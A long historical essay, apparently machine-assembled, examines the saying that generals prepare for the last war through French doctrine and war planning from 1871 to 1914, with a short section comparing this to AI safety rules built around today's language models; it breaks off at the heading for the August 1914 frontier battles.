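# Military planning for the previous war: the Maginot Line, the offensive doctrines of 1914, and AI safety rules built on today's language models

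## The charge that armies prepare for the last war

"Generals always prepare for the last war" is a common criticism of military planning. The charge is that officers study their most recent war in peacetime, train and equip their men to fight another like it, and suffer for it when the next war turns out differently. Journalists, politicians and soldiers have repeated it for about a century. Bankers and economists began using it in the 1940s, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have done so more recently.

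The charge rests mostly on two cases. One is the summer of 1914, when European armies, especially the French, went to war committed to attacking. Winston Churchill, in *The Gathering Storm* (1948), describes French infantry in blue tunics and red trousers marching forward while their bands played, and the Germans sitting down and shooting them. According to the usual account, modern rifles and machine guns had already made such attacks hopeless, and anyone who had paid attention to recent wars would have known it.

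The other case is the Maginot Line, the belt of forts that France built along its border with Germany after the First World War. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the French wanted to avoid losing another generation of young men, so they built a barrier that would make any German attack ruinous for the attackers. In May 1940 German tanks came through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills beyond the strongest forts, and France was out of the war in about six weeks. Haeghebaert (2020), writing for the US Army War College, treats the "famously disastrous" Maginot Line as a clear example of the adage.

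### Where the saying comes from

The saying that armies prepare for the last war is older than the French defeat of 1940, with which most people now associate it. O'Toole (2026), in *Proverb Origin*, traces it to November 1919, a year after the armistice, when the British journalist Robert Blatchford complained that the ordinary statesman or military man "always prepares for the last war". The American humourist Arthur "Bugs" Baer made a joke of it in December 1920. An earlier example may turn up, since the idea can be worded in many ways and a search for one wording will miss others.

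Early on, writers aimed the remark at visiting European statesmen (1923), big fleets (1927) and military correspondents (1928). Generals became the usual target only around 1930, and by then people were already repeating the remark as something they had heard. Popik, in *Generals always fight the last war*, quotes an American engineer officer, J. L. Schley, who wrote in January 1929 that "it has been said critically" that many armies spend peacetime studying how to fight the last war. A French version appeared in 1933, and a marketing journal in 1934 called the saying "rather common among the critics of the military profession".

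There is little evidence that the saying came from Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister at the end of the First World War, though some people credit him. The earliest attribution in O'Toole's list is from a 1938 book by Valentine Williams, published nine years after Clemenceau died, which only remarks in passing on what follows "if Clemenceau was right".

O'Toole's last example comes from April 1940, a month before the German attack in the west, so the phrase was not coined to explain the fall of France. Writers in the 1930s could cite 1914 as an example. *Generals are always fighting the last war* (Goranson, 2007) cites a Washington Post column from November 1936 about Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who had predicted trench warfare well before it happened. The columnist wrote that the general staffs ignored Bloch because they were, as always, preparing for the last war. The column then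 quoted a correction from the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who said they were preparing "for the war before the last".

### Doctrine, war plans and the offence-defence balance

To say that an army "prepared" for something is vague, because armies prepare in several ways and can get one right and another wrong.

Doctrine is an army's official teaching on how to fight, set down in regulations and practised in training. Scales (2019), in *The Great Duality and the Future of the Army*, calls it "an army's game plan". For example, a manual might forbid infantry to advance on any enemy trench until artillery has shelled it for an hour.

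A war plan is a set of instructions for a particular war: where forces assemble, where they go and what they attack or hold. For instance, if the northern neighbour invades, a certain corps boards trains on the second day, gets off at a certain river and holds three bridges. Doctrine covers how the corps should defend a bridge, so soldiers with excellent doctrine can still be sent to the wrong place if the plan is wrong.

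The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to take ground compared with holding it, given the weapons of the day. If two machine guns cover a field 800 metres wide from the far side, men on foot need about ten minutes to cross it, under fire the whole way, and the balance favours the defender. Attackers in bulletproof vehicles travelling at 20 miles an hour cross it in a minute and a half. Those are roughly the speeds Scales has in mind when he compares 1916, when attackers walked, with 1940.

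Planners have to act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence is stronger, and they find out whether they were right only when war begins. In the standard account, the armies of 1914 underestimated the difficulty of attacking, and the French of 1940 that of defending. The balance is not obvious from the weapons alone. Churchill wrote that the growth of firepower between the wars "cut both ways", and admitted that in the first months of the Second World War he shared the general belief in the strength of the defensive.

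### Four conditions

As people normally use it, the charge is too easy to bring. Every army learns something from its last war and every new war is in some way new, so a critic can say of almost any beaten army that it prepared for the last one. For the charge to explain a defeat, four things have to be true:

1. Borrowed model: planners took their picture of the next war from the last one.
2. Costly commitment: they built that picture into things that are slow or expensive to change.
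3. Relevant difference: the next war differed from the last in a way that mattered.
4. Failure caused by that difference: the army failed because of it, and not because of something else.

Showing that an army took its model of war from the last one is harder than it looks, because people can draw different lessons from the same war. In Stars and Stripes' *Army planners make predictable mistakes, historian says*, the military historian Brian McAllister Linn asks, "What version of the last war are they preparing to fight?" and answers that it depends on who is remembering it. Another historian, Williamson Murray, goes further in a passage that appears in The Dupuy Institute's *The Uncongenial Lessons of Past Conflicts* (2016). He thinks that armies mostly study whatever makes them comfortable, then relearn in combat, with heavy losses, what was already plain when the previous war ended. If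 he is right about a given army, its picture of war came from its own preferences, and it used the last war only for examples. A weakness of this view is that after a defeat, almost any lesson an army drew can be made to look like the comfortable one. Evidence from before the war, such as regulations, exercises and staff papers, would settle the matter by showing where the planners got their ideas and what they did with the evidence against them.

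Commitment that is hard to reverse belongs on the list because a wrong guess does little harm if an army can drop it quickly. Scales describes how a vision of future war becomes a concept and then an opinion, which people defend because their influence depends on it. Investments, programmes, weapons and units follow. Concrete fortifications are the obvious example, but training can be just as hard to undo. An officer who has taught one way of attacking for ten years will not quickly switch to another, and neither will the men he taught.

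Preparing for the last war is sometimes sensible. American Heritage's *Fighting The Last War, and the Next One* makes this point about the long age of black powder and sailing ships, when weapons barely changed and the lessons of one war usually held good in the next. Napoleon was an exception, since he beat one opponent after another with much the same firearms as theirs. Armed forces can also change too early. Naval Gazing's *Fighting the Last War* (2025), a post on a naval history blog, gives the example of Billy Mitchell, the American airman who declared in 1920 that aircraft had made the battleship obsolete. Aircraft took decades to displace the battleship, and a navy that had scrapped its battleships on Mitchell's word would have been in serious trouble in a war in 1925.

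The same post argues that the evidence is skewed, because people remember when cautious officers were wrong and forget when they were right. For example, critics declared the battleship obsolete because of the ram, the torpedo and the submarine, but few people now hold those forecasts against them. A list of famous disasters therefore cannot show how often armies fail in this way. Preparing for something close to the last war might even usually be the better choice.

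The main difficulty with the charge is establishing cause, as an invented case shows. A small republic once beat off an invasion across the river on its eastern border. Its generals expect the next invasion to come the same way, and over fifteen years they spend most of the army's money on forts along the bank. Meanwhile the enemy learns to land soldiers behind the forts by glider, which nobody did in the last war. When war comes, the glider troops capture two forts and kill several hundred men before the defenders round them up. In the same week, the republic's commander believes a false report of a landing on the west coast and sends all his reserves there. The enemy crosses the river in ordinary boats, exactly as before, at the stretch where those reserves should have been, and takes the capital.

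The republic's defeat came from bad intelligence and one man's decision. It would have lost even without the gliders, because the boats would still have crossed an empty stretch of river. Even if the generals had foreseen the gliders and guarded against them perfectly, the reserves would still have gone to the wrong coast because of the false report. The newspapers would certainly write that the republic had prepared for the last war, since they could point to a borrowed model, an expensive commitment, and a new form of attack that did real damage.

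Real cases are seldom this clear. Suppose the commander believed the report only because the glider troops had cut his telephone lines to the coast. The new way of fighting would then be one of the causes after all, and historians could argue for decades about how much it contributed. There has been a similar argument about France's defeat in 1940. Churchill thought that the Maginot Line weakened French vigilance, and he agreed that the French army had prepared for the last war. Yet he also called the Line "a wise and prudent measure" and regretted that the French had not extended it along the river Meuse because Marshal Pétain had ruled out an attack through the Ardennes. A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that the forts caused France's defeat.

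### The puzzle

The two standard cases do not fit together very well, because they suggest opposite lessons about how much attention planners should pay to the last war. Critics say the generals of 1914 took too little notice of recent wars. Jonathan Bailey, a British soldier and historian whose argument appears in Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For*, holds that the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 gave clear signs of what was coming and that armies generally failed to heed them. French generals after 1918, by contrast, are criticized for taking too much notice of the war they had just won.

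Historians have disputed both halves of the charge. Robert Citino, writing for HistoryNet, calls it "laughable" to suppose that the generals of 1914 had missed the lessons of the Russo-Japanese War. Every great power sent observers, and staff officers studied their reports in detail. They knew about the trenches, the machine guns and the appalling casualties, but also that Japan had attacked repeatedly and won. Citino argues that a European staff officer reading those reports in 1910 could reasonably conclude that the side that kept attacking and could bear the losses would win.

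In *The Past as Prologue*, Murray and Sinnreich call the idea that armies do badly because they study only their last war one of the "great myths" of the twentieth century. In their account, the Germans examined the tactical failures of 1914–18 with "brutal honesty", while the British paid the subject little attention until 1932 and the French reinterpreted their own experience to suit what they already preferred. If they are right, the army that won in 1940 was the one that had studied the previous war most seriously, which is nearly the opposite of the proverb.

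None of this clears the planners of 1914 or the French high command. A general can study a war closely and still learn the wrong lesson, as Citino's staff officer arguably did. But it means that how much attention an army paid to its last war explains little by itself. Two armies can draw opposite conclusions from the same fighting, so an explanation has to include which conclusions each one drew and why it kept them.

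### Why people in AI safety use the comparison

People who work on AI safety use the comparison because they too are preparing for something that keeps changing. Since 2022 most of their attention has gone to language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation. An AI safety regime has grown up around these models, made up of the laws, company policies, tests and monitoring meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The fear is that this regime fits the systems its designers had in front of them and will fit later ones badly. Leicht's *A Moving Target* begins with the guns of Singapore, which the British had ready for an attack from the sea when the Japanese came overland, and argues that European lawmakers kept writing rules for a kind of AI that had changed by the time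 they finished. Safety research may have the same problem. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Jan Leike describes work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as still "on easy mode", because the models it had dealt with were not yet really superhuman. There may also be little chance to rebuild the regime later. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht expects the first big AI shock to fix political positions and produce laws that will be hard to change even after later shocks, so that there will be at best "one AI Maginot Line".

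## 1871 to 1905: what France learned from defeat and from distant wars

France went to war with Prussia and its German allies in July 1870. By early September the Germans had captured Emperor Napoleon III and one of his two main armies at Sedan, and the other army surrendered at Metz in October. In the peace of 1871, France gave up Alsace and part of Lorraine and agreed to pay five billion francs. Most of the men who led the French army in 1914 had been students or young soldiers during the war, and they spent their careers preparing for another war with Germany.

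### How French officers explained the defeat

The defeat had practical causes. *Août 1914*, an article on the French military history site Theatrum Belli, cites obsolete artillery and a botched mobilisation that left the army well short of men. The French infantry had an excellent rifle, the Chassepot. A man could load it lying down and hit dense formations up to a kilometre away, according to Jouko's *Tulta päin!*, a Finnish article on French military thought. But the Prussians had rifled, breech-loading cannon. Two battles fought near Metz within three days in August 1870 each caused about 33,000 casualties across both sides.

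The officers who taught and wrote in the following decades mostly believed instead that the French had lost because they waited passively and let the enemy gain the moral ascendancy. Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in 1918, mainly blamed the defensive doctrine in his lectures at the French staff college around 1900, translated as *The Principles of War*. Theatrum Belli's complaint that these theorists forgot how strictly defensive French doctrine had been in 1870 is therefore unfair to Foch, at least. He quoted the German general Colmar von der Goltz, who thought that the French had put their faith in their new firearms and had ruined their army's spirit by teaching it to stand and wait. Foch added that French commanders had looked for strong positions that would save the country, planned to cross the Rhine without settling where or how, and prepared for battle as if for a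 parade.

Foch also criticized the French army of 1870 for what amounted to preparing for the last war. France had won wars with limited aims in 1854 and 1859, and it kept a small army drawn from the poorest and least educated part of the nation. Prussia had adopted conscription and was ready to fight with its whole strength. Foch's remedy was to go back further, to the French Revolution and Napoleon, because he believed that wars between whole nations had returned. Liddell Hart's description of general staffs preparing "for the war before the last" therefore fits Foch fairly well.

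The charge of passivity has some merit. At Mars-la-Tour, on 16 August 1870, Marshal Bazaine heavily outnumbered the Prussians in front of him and did little to exploit his advantage. But passivity does not explain why so many French reservists arrived late or why the Prussian artillery was better.

By 1900 the French state had dealt with many of these practical causes of the defeat of 1870, despite what its theorists wrote. Cosson (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*, describes how France copied the German systems of conscription and staff work during the 1870s, after long debate. In 1897 the army adopted a 75-millimetre field gun that could fire fifteen rounds a minute and was better than any other army's. These reforms may be part of the reason the moral explanation lasted so well in the classroom, since an officer could no longer do much about the size of the army but could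 still improve its spirit.

### Forts, regulations and the staff college

For about twenty years, the defeat mainly made the French cautious rather than leading straight to the offensives of 1914. From 1874 General Raymond Séré de Rivières, an army engineer, built belts of forts around Verdun, Toul, Épinal and Belfort to close the new eastern frontier. Cosson notes that French war plans of the 1870s and 1880s were also defensive. The planners became bolder after an 1889 recruitment law enlarged the army and France allied with Russia in 1892. They now kept a large force in the centre, ready to counterattack wherever the Germans came.

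The tactical regulations were also cautious at first, in line with what the war of 1870 had shown about firepower. Those of 1875 gave up attacks in columns, the deep, packed formations of Napoleon's day, because artillery could now destroy them from far away. Infantry was to attack in a series of firing lines instead. The field regulations of 1883 warned that frontal attacks might fail and advised combining them with an attack on the enemy's flank. Artillery had to beat down the defenders' fire until the infantry was close enough to charge.

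Charles Ardant du Picq, a French colonel who died in 1870 at the head of his regiment, took a different approach in *Études sur le combat* ("Studies on combat"), published in 1880. In Jouko's summary, he held that men had not changed even though weapons had, and that battle was above all a test of whether men could master their fear. Long-range fire made this harder because it scattered soldiers and left each to face death more or less alone. A close formation helped, since men drew courage from their neighbours and officers. Ardant du Picq believed individual rifle fire mostly wasted cartridges. He argued that a man who crouches for long in a firing position loses his nerve before an enemy who keeps coming, and that the defender was therefore always at a moral disadvantage.

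The point about fear was serious, because scattered men are hard to lead and tend to stop. But it doesn't show that attackers have stronger nerves than defenders, since attackers are afraid too and usually have to stand up, which exposes them to fire.

Similar ideas soon reached the new staff college, which opened in 1876. Students there in 1884–85 learned that a force could beat one twice its size if it was morally superior, and that marching round an enemy's flank mostly gave the enemy time to react. Foch later made the case more formally. As Foch (1911), in *Des principes de la guerre*, the French text of his lectures, tells it, the old teachers had admitted that the result of a war depends on many variables, some of them moral and some material:

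f(a, b, c, … k, l, m) = 0

Because nobody could measure the moral variables, the teachers assumed that they were equal on both sides and dropped them. This left f(k, l, m) = 0, which covered only things like weapons, supplies, ground and numbers. They concluded that the side with more men, better guns and cleverer positions wins, although Napoleon had repeatedly shown otherwise. Foch was right that a quantity can matter even if it is hard to measure. But he went further and called defeat a purely moral result, the discouragement and terror of the beaten side.

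The regulations of the next twenty years moved back and forth between these views. By the turn of the century French infantry was again supposed to attack *coude à coude*, elbow to elbow. *A Dubious Lesson Derived from the Boer and Russo-Japanese Wars* (Roads to the Great War, 2020) explains that the 1904 revision dropped this formation and had small groups advance in turn, each covering the others. Theatrum Belli considers the infantry regulations of 1895, as updated in 1904, perfectly coherent. They put the attack first and required troops to press it whatever the losses. They also recognized that weapons were far more destructive than in 1870, and called for careful use of ground and close work with the artillery.

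### Foch's arithmetic

In the lectures Foch also tried to prove that better firearms help the attacker. He was answering officers who argued from hit rates on the rifle range that attack was hopeless and that every improvement in weapons was another reason to stay on the defensive. Foch replied with the battle of the Alma (1854), in the Crimean War, which the French had won even though umpires in an exercise would have given it to the Russians because of the steep ground they held. He then offered what he called a mathematical demonstration.

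If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires one shot a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more shots a minute than the defenders. With rifles that fire ten shots a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch concluded that the attackers' advantage in fire grows quickly as rifles improve.

| | Attackers' shots per minute | Defenders' shots per minute | Attackers' surplus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shot per man | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 to 1 |
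| Ten shots per man | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 to 1 |
| Ten shots per man, defenders in cover | 20,000 (worth 4,000) | 10,000 | −6,000 | 2 to 5 |

The subtraction is wrong because bullets from the two sides do not cancel out, so the defenders' 10,000 shots still arrive. A tenfold rate of fire multiplies the danger to both sides by ten and leaves the ratio at 2 to 1, so the fight goes faster without shifting in the attackers' favour.

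Foch's sum also leaves out cover. If the defenders are in a trench that cuts each man's chance of being hit to a fifth, the attackers' 20,000 shots are only as effective as 4,000, against the defenders' 10,000. These totals slightly overstate the attackers' disadvantage, because twice as many men share the incoming fire. Each defender now faces the equivalent of four shots a minute and each attacker five, so the attackers narrowly lose. With 3,000 attackers, each defender would face the equivalent of six and each attacker a little over three, so the attackers would win. Foch was therefore right that enough men in the right place can overcome a strong defence, but this does not depend on the rate of fire.

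The rate of fire matters most while the attackers are crossing open ground, where it works against them. Suppose they need ten minutes to reach the trench, because men walk no faster than before, and one defender's shot in a hundred hits somebody. At one shot a minute, 1,000 defenders fire 10,000 rounds and hit 100 men. With the tenfold increase in Foch's example, they fire 100,000 rounds and hit 1,000 men, half of the attacking force.

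Critics have often used the passage against Foch. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984), an influential article on the origins of the First World War, cites it as an example of the mystical arguments that hid the strength of the defence. The article presents it as a claim about machine guns, although Foch's calculation is about rifles. The passage takes up one page of a long book, and Foch probably did not rest his belief in the attack on it. Straight afterwards he added that the attackers' moral superiority would grow faster still, a claim that no calculation could show.

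### Bloch's forecast

Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker, had considered the same rifles and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His huge study of future war came out in Russian in 1898 and in an abridged English edition a year later. Bloch argued that magazine rifles and smokeless powder would let unseen men kill at great distances. Both armies would have to dig trenches, and neither would be able to cross the ground between them. No battle could decide the war, so it would continue until food and credit ran out. 1914-1918-Online's *Imagined War* (2025) quotes his warning of "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations".

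In October 1901 the *Petit Parisien*, one of the most widely read newspapers in France, discussed Bloch's book on its front page. The paper contrasted it with the views of Mikhail Dragomirov, a Russian general with many French admirers, who thought that courage still decided battles. It also objected that more fire does not necessarily mean more hits. This is fair, since frightened men shoot badly, but soldiers who fire ten times as fast will still score more hits unless their aim becomes at least ten times worse.

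Bloch predicted the fighting of 1915 better than almost any soldier did, but he misjudged its consequences. He thought that industrial states could not sustain a long war, but they borrowed, rationed food, turned their factories over to munitions and fought for more than four years. The Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires did eventually collapse, so he was wrong more about the timing than the danger. The deadlock also ended, as armies had learned by 1918 to break into trench lines with tanks and better artillery methods. Bloch also hoped that rulers who understood what such a war would bring would not start one.

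Officers before 1914 could not know any of that, but they could see that Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 by attacking men in trenches. This seemed to contradict the theory of Bloch, who had died in 1902.

### South Africa and Manchuria

Britain and the two Boer republics went to war in South Africa in October 1899, in the first large-scale test of the new rifles. At Colenso that December, British troops advanced on Boer riflemen hidden along a river and lost about 1,100 men, while the Boers lost around 40. After such battles, British junior officers often hesitated to press attacks. From 1902 Britain rewrote its training manuals to give more weight to firepower, and the French revision of 1904 did the same.

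French officers disagreed about what Colenso meant. Cosson reports that some took it as a warning that infantry and artillery could no longer show themselves in the open, while others saw a colonial campaign with little bearing on Europe. The doubters had reason for doubt, since the Boers were mounted farmers who knew the country and were often excellent shots, and Britain won the war.

The next war was harder to dismiss because both sides had modern armies. Russia and Japan fought it in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, from February 1904 to September 1905. Cosson writes that foreign observers found enormous battlefields that looked empty because everyone was hiding, trenches everywhere, barbed wire, and fighting that went on day and night for a week at a time without a clear result.

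At Port Arthur, a fortified Russian naval base, Japanese infantry attacked repeatedly through the wire. Japan took the base in January 1905, and common estimates put its losses in the siege at nearly 60,000 killed and wounded, about twice those of the garrison. Japan also won at Mukden in February and March 1905, where, by Foch's count, up to 330,000 men on each side fought along a front of more than 100 kilometres. The Japanese lost about 75,000 killed and wounded there. Russian losses were nearly 90,000, but that figure includes more than 20,000 missing or captured.

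In *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (Lone and Towle, 1998), the military historian Philip Towle gives a fairly unheroic account of how the Japanese won. They broke into Port Arthur by smashing its defences with heavy artillery, and they forced the Russians out of Liaoyang and Mukden by marching round their flanks. Both armies spread their infantry out as the war went on. Several British officers attached to them reported this, and it matched what the British had learned in South Africa.

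### One war, two readings

Many readers of the reports concluded that the bayonet had won the war. General François de Négrier, whose *Lessons from the Russo-Japanese War* made him one of the best-known French writers on the conflict, described a Japanese line that lost whole units to Russian fire but kept advancing until the defenders ran. The British brigadier Launcelot Kiggell said that the War Office had been wrong to think firepower decisive after the war in South Africa, and that the fighting in Manchuria had proved this. In Germany, Colonel William Balck agreed about the value of the bayonet.

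As Citino points out, the reports recorded Japanese victories as well as losses, so officers could read them in two ways. They could conclude from the casualties that fire made attack ruinous, or from the positions captured that determined men could succeed despite heavy losses. The Japanese had combined heavy guns, night attacks, flank marches and great courage, and nobody could refight Mukden without one of them to see which had mattered. The Russians had mostly stood on the defensive and lost, which made passivity look fatal again, as it had in 1870.

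One French staff officer held both views. In *Critical Study of German Tactics and of the New German Regulations*, De Pardieu (1912) noted that bayonets and other side arms had caused eight per cent of the losses in Manchuria, almost as many as artillery, and thought the figures needed no explanation. But if side arms and artillery together caused less than a fifth of the losses, rifles and machine guns must have caused nearly all the rest. De Pardieu also insisted that between 800 and 400 metres from the enemy, men could cross open ground only by filtering forward or in small, widely spaced groups, running or crawling. He said that the Russians and the Japanese agreed on this and that the matter was settled. He evidently saw no conflict between advancing this way and finishing with the bayonet, and perhaps there is none if enough men reach the enemy.

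Observers could easily explain away evidence that did not fit their views. Towle points out that cavalry achieved little in Manchuria, and that most of the British observers blamed poor horsemen or unsuitable ground. The Japanese also kept the observers away from much of the fighting. The British war correspondents studied in Nordlund's *The Spirit of the Age* (2013) wrote frankly about the carnage at Port Arthur, but decided that society would have to adapt to bear such losses.

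Victory also weakened Japan more than it appeared from Europe. The historian Stewart Lone, in his half of Lone and Towle, writes that the Japanese failed to surround the main Russian army at Mukden, and that Field Marshal Yamagata, the chief of staff, then recognised that Japan could not go on with the war. The Japanese also believed that Russia would soon send another half a million men, whom they had no way to counter. Yamagata asked the prime minister to tell the public that Japan was seeking peace for financial reasons, without mentioning the army's exhaustion, but the prime minister refused. A French officer who took Japan's victory as proof that determined attackers win should have asked how much longer Japan could have kept attacking.

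Foch responded in two prefaces to new editions of his lectures. In November 1905, two months after the peace, he admitted that nobody yet knew enough about the fighting in Manchuria to judge the tactics. But he was sure the war had confirmed his "immutable truths": an attack that manoeuvres overcomes all resistance in the end, and passive defence leads to disaster. It is hard to see how he could have been so certain while knowing so little about how the Japanese had won, and he seems to have looked to the war for examples of what he already believed.

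By May 1911 Foch knew much more, and his second preface summarises modern battle well. It covers smokeless powder, invisible defenders, trenches, night attacks, hand grenades and the return of siege methods. Attacking troops now came under fire 5,000 or 6,000 metres from the enemy and suffered badly on the way. Foch concluded that the attacker could not use fewer men or attack in less depth, since he would lose so many before he arrived. Foch also thought the attacker had to keep attacking the front, even where it was formidable, or the defenders there would reinforce the threatened flank. Another officer might have concluded from the same evidence that frontal attacks now lost too many men. But Foch also wanted careful preparation, manoeuvre and heavy fire to go with the assault, which is more than some of the younger officers around Colonel de Grandmaison were asking for by then.

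## 1905 to 1914: the offensive doctrine, the war plans and the first battles

Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, a former pupil of Foch, became the best-known spokesman for the younger officers who wanted more attacking and less caution. *La notion de sûreté et l'engagement des grandes unités* ("The idea of security and the engagement of large units") (Grandmaison, 1911) contains two lectures he gave to general staff officers in February 1911. The 76-page book discusses how armies and corps, formations of tens of thousands of men, should enter a battle, not how infantry should cross a field. Later writers often treat it as the founding text of *offensive à outrance*, the offensive "to the utmost", although its subject was narrower than that.

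French commanders at the time opened a battle with what Cosson calls a "safety combat". A forward force met and held the enemy, and the commander then struck a weak point with a mass of infantry, artillery and cavalry he had kept in reserve. Grandmaison thought this had become a habit of waiting. A general who insisted on knowing what the enemy was doing before committing himself would always be reacting to the enemy's moves. Grandmaison wanted generals to attack at once and in strength, because an enemy busy defending himself has little chance to manoeuvre. The speed of the attack would provide the protection that had come from scouts and advance guards. He told his listeners that in the offensive, imprudence was the best security, and that they should carry the offensive spirit to excess.

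This makes some sense, because commanders who wait for certainty do lose opportunities. But it works only if the enemy is off balance when the attack comes. If he is stronger than expected or already in position, the attacker discovers this after committing his whole force instead of a small part of it.

### What the regulations said

The French army issued new regulations for large formations and for field service at the end of 1913, and for infantry in April 1914. In the regulations for large formations, it declared that it was returning to its traditions and now accepted no other law than the offensive. *No other law* is also the title of a RAND Corporation paper on the French army, discussed below. Theatrum Belli quotes an equally exalted introduction from 1913, in which battles are "above all moral struggles", success goes to the side with the stronger will even if it has lost more men,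 and one great battle might be enough to decide the war.

The rules that followed were much more sober. They differed little from those of 1904 and still called for men to advance in small groups that covered one another, not shoulder to shoulder, with careful use of ground and constant supporting fire. *France and the Great War, 1914–1918* (Smith, Audoin-Rouzeau and Becker, 2003) describes how, under the infantry regulations of April 1914, control of an attack passed down by stages from the regiment to the battalion, the company and the section. Dispersed groups would then come together for the final rush with the bayonet.

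Few officers had time to learn the new regulations, because war broke out within a year of the first and less than four months after the last. The French also treated regulations as partly optional, and officers were asked in an introduction to respect them as far as they could. The army rewrote them so often that many officers stopped reading them. According to Theatrum Belli, all anyone remembered was the exalted introduction.

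General Édouard de Castelnau, who became Joffre's deputy, had warned of this in 1911 in a lecture entitled "De la doctrine". He complained that the staff college and the military press taught one thing while the regulations taught another. Two generations of officers had trained under the rules of 1895 and their revision of 1904, he said, and nobody could undo that training with an article or a book. The lecture made his reputation but annoyed the younger officers who later surrounded Joffre.

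The German infantry regulations of 1906 also put the attack first and required troops to press it whatever the losses, while recognizing how destructive weapons had become. Weapons and Warfare's *Strategy and Tactics* describes the German method as winning superiority of fire before advancing, with fire and movement supporting each other. The Germans also gave morale great importance. 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* argues that they did so because officers saw willpower as the only way to cope with a battlefield that nobody fully understood, not because they were hostile to technology.

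The two armies differed more in how they used their regulations than in what the regulations said. The Germans brought the regulations of their other arms into line with the infantry's, and by August 1914 three yearly intakes of recruits had trained in these methods.

### The choice of 1911

While officers argued about how to attack, the high command had to decide where to deploy the army. General Victor Michel, who headed the Superior Council of War, expected the Germans to come through Belgium. French planners had suspected this since 1904, but according to Cosson they did not formally address it until Michel's short time in charge in 1911. Michel proposed placing about a million men on a line from Verdun through Namur to Antwerp and merely holding the frontier with Alsace and Lorraine. To find so many men, he wanted to use reservists alongside regular troops from the first days of the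 war.

The council rejected the plan in July 1911, and the government removed Michel. Most regular officers had a low opinion of reservists, and many politicians wanted an army that would recover the lost provinces. A better argument against the plan was that Namur and Antwerp were in neutral Belgium, which France could not enter first without risking British support. The French therefore had to either wait for the Germans to cross the border or attack somewhere else, and the only other place was the difficult ground of Lorraine.

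Michel was right about the German route, and right that reservists could fight in the front line, since the Germans used theirs there in 1914. His plan might still have failed, because the Germans could have learned of it and attacked the weakly held front in Lorraine. But it was designed for the war that came, so the men who rejected it could not claim that nobody had imagined such a war.

A decree of 28 July 1911 replaced him with General Joseph Joffre, a calm and politically moderate engineer who was very good at logistics, and gave Joffre much greater powers. Joffre would both prepare the army for war and command it in wartime. Those roles had been split between two generals because republican politicians feared a general with too much power. The Agadir crisis, a confrontation with Germany over Morocco that summer, had made them more willing to take that risk.

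### Plan XVII and the directive of February 1914

Joffre's Plan XVII, which came into force in the spring of 1914, was a concentration plan, although it has a reputation as a plan to charge into Lorraine. On mobilisation, reservists would report to their depots and bring the regiments up to strength. Trains would then carry five armies to assembly areas in the north-east, with the Fourth Army behind the other four. If the Germans entered Belgium, the Fifth Army would shift to the left and the Fourth would move up into the gap. The plan left Joffre to decide what the armies would do next.

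| Army | Commander | Assembly area | Defeat in August 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Dubail | Around Épinal | Sarrebourg, 20 August |
| Second | Castelnau | Around Nancy | Morhange, 20 August |
| Third | Ruffey | Around Verdun | Southern Ardennes, 22 August |
| Fourth | Langle de Cary | Behind the others | Northern Ardennes, 22 August |
| Fifth | Lanrezac | On the left, towards Belgium | River Sambre, 21–23 August |

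This arrangement suited two different ways of fighting. Castelnau described one in a sketch of about fifty pages. France would stand on the defensive until it knew how many Germans were marching through Belgium and how wide a sweep they were making. It would then choose the best place for a very strong counterattack. Joffre apparently never read the sketch. When Castelnau joined Joffre's headquarters at the end of 1915, he found it at the bottom of a drawer. Joffre believed a plan of operations belonged to the commander-in-chief and his closest staff, who should not show it to anyone else or discuss it beforehand.

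Joffre's army commanders had only a secret directive of 7 February 1914 to work from. He intended "to advance, all forces united, to the attack of the German armies". He planned two main attacks, one on the right between the Vosges mountains and the Moselle below Toul, and the other on the left, north of a line from Verdun to Metz. The directive was otherwise vague. Smith and colleagues date the decision to attack in Alsace and Lorraine to August 1914, but the directive shows that Joffre had already chosen where to attack in Lorraine six months earlier.

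Three of the five future army commanders, Ruffey, Lanrezac and Castelnau, objected. When Ruffey told Joffre that events would not go as Joffre expected, Joffre replied that this was how he conceived them. Lanrezac sent a note to the new chief of staff, General Belin, in early July 1914, and a member of parliament found it after the war, still in its sealed envelope. Castelnau had attached his objections to the sketch in the drawer. A military writer using the initials "A. G." had also argued for a strategic defensive before the war, and complained in *Les batailles de la frontière* that France had done the opposite of what he recommended.

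Joffre had reasons to attack early. On a visit to Russia in the summer of 1913, he had promised that France would take the offensive within eleven days of the outbreak of war, and the Russians had promised to do so within fifteen. After the war he claimed that he had meant his first attack only to open the battle, not to win it immediately, but Cosson doubts this.

Germany planned to attack France through Belgium. In a memorandum of December 1905, the retiring chief of the general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, proposed to march round the French fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army in about forty days, and then turn east against Russia. For decades historians read this as the blueprint for 1914. The American historian Terence Zuber challenged that reading after copies of lost staff papers came to light in the 1990s. According to *Pre-war Military Planning*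 (Seligmann, 2019), Zuber pointed out that the memorandum called for 96 divisions when Germany had 72, and concluded that Schlieffen's real aim was to get a bigger army and that "there never was a 'Schlieffen Plan'". Most historians have not accepted his conclusion, but they now agree that Schlieffen tried out many ideas and that his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, changed the scheme a good deal. Moltke left the Netherlands alone so that a blockaded Germany could still trade through Dutch ports, and he assigned eight new divisions to defend Alsace and Lorraine. He also expected a long war, which is hard to reconcile with a belief in the forty-day timetable.

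### The Battle of the Frontiers, 20 to 23 August

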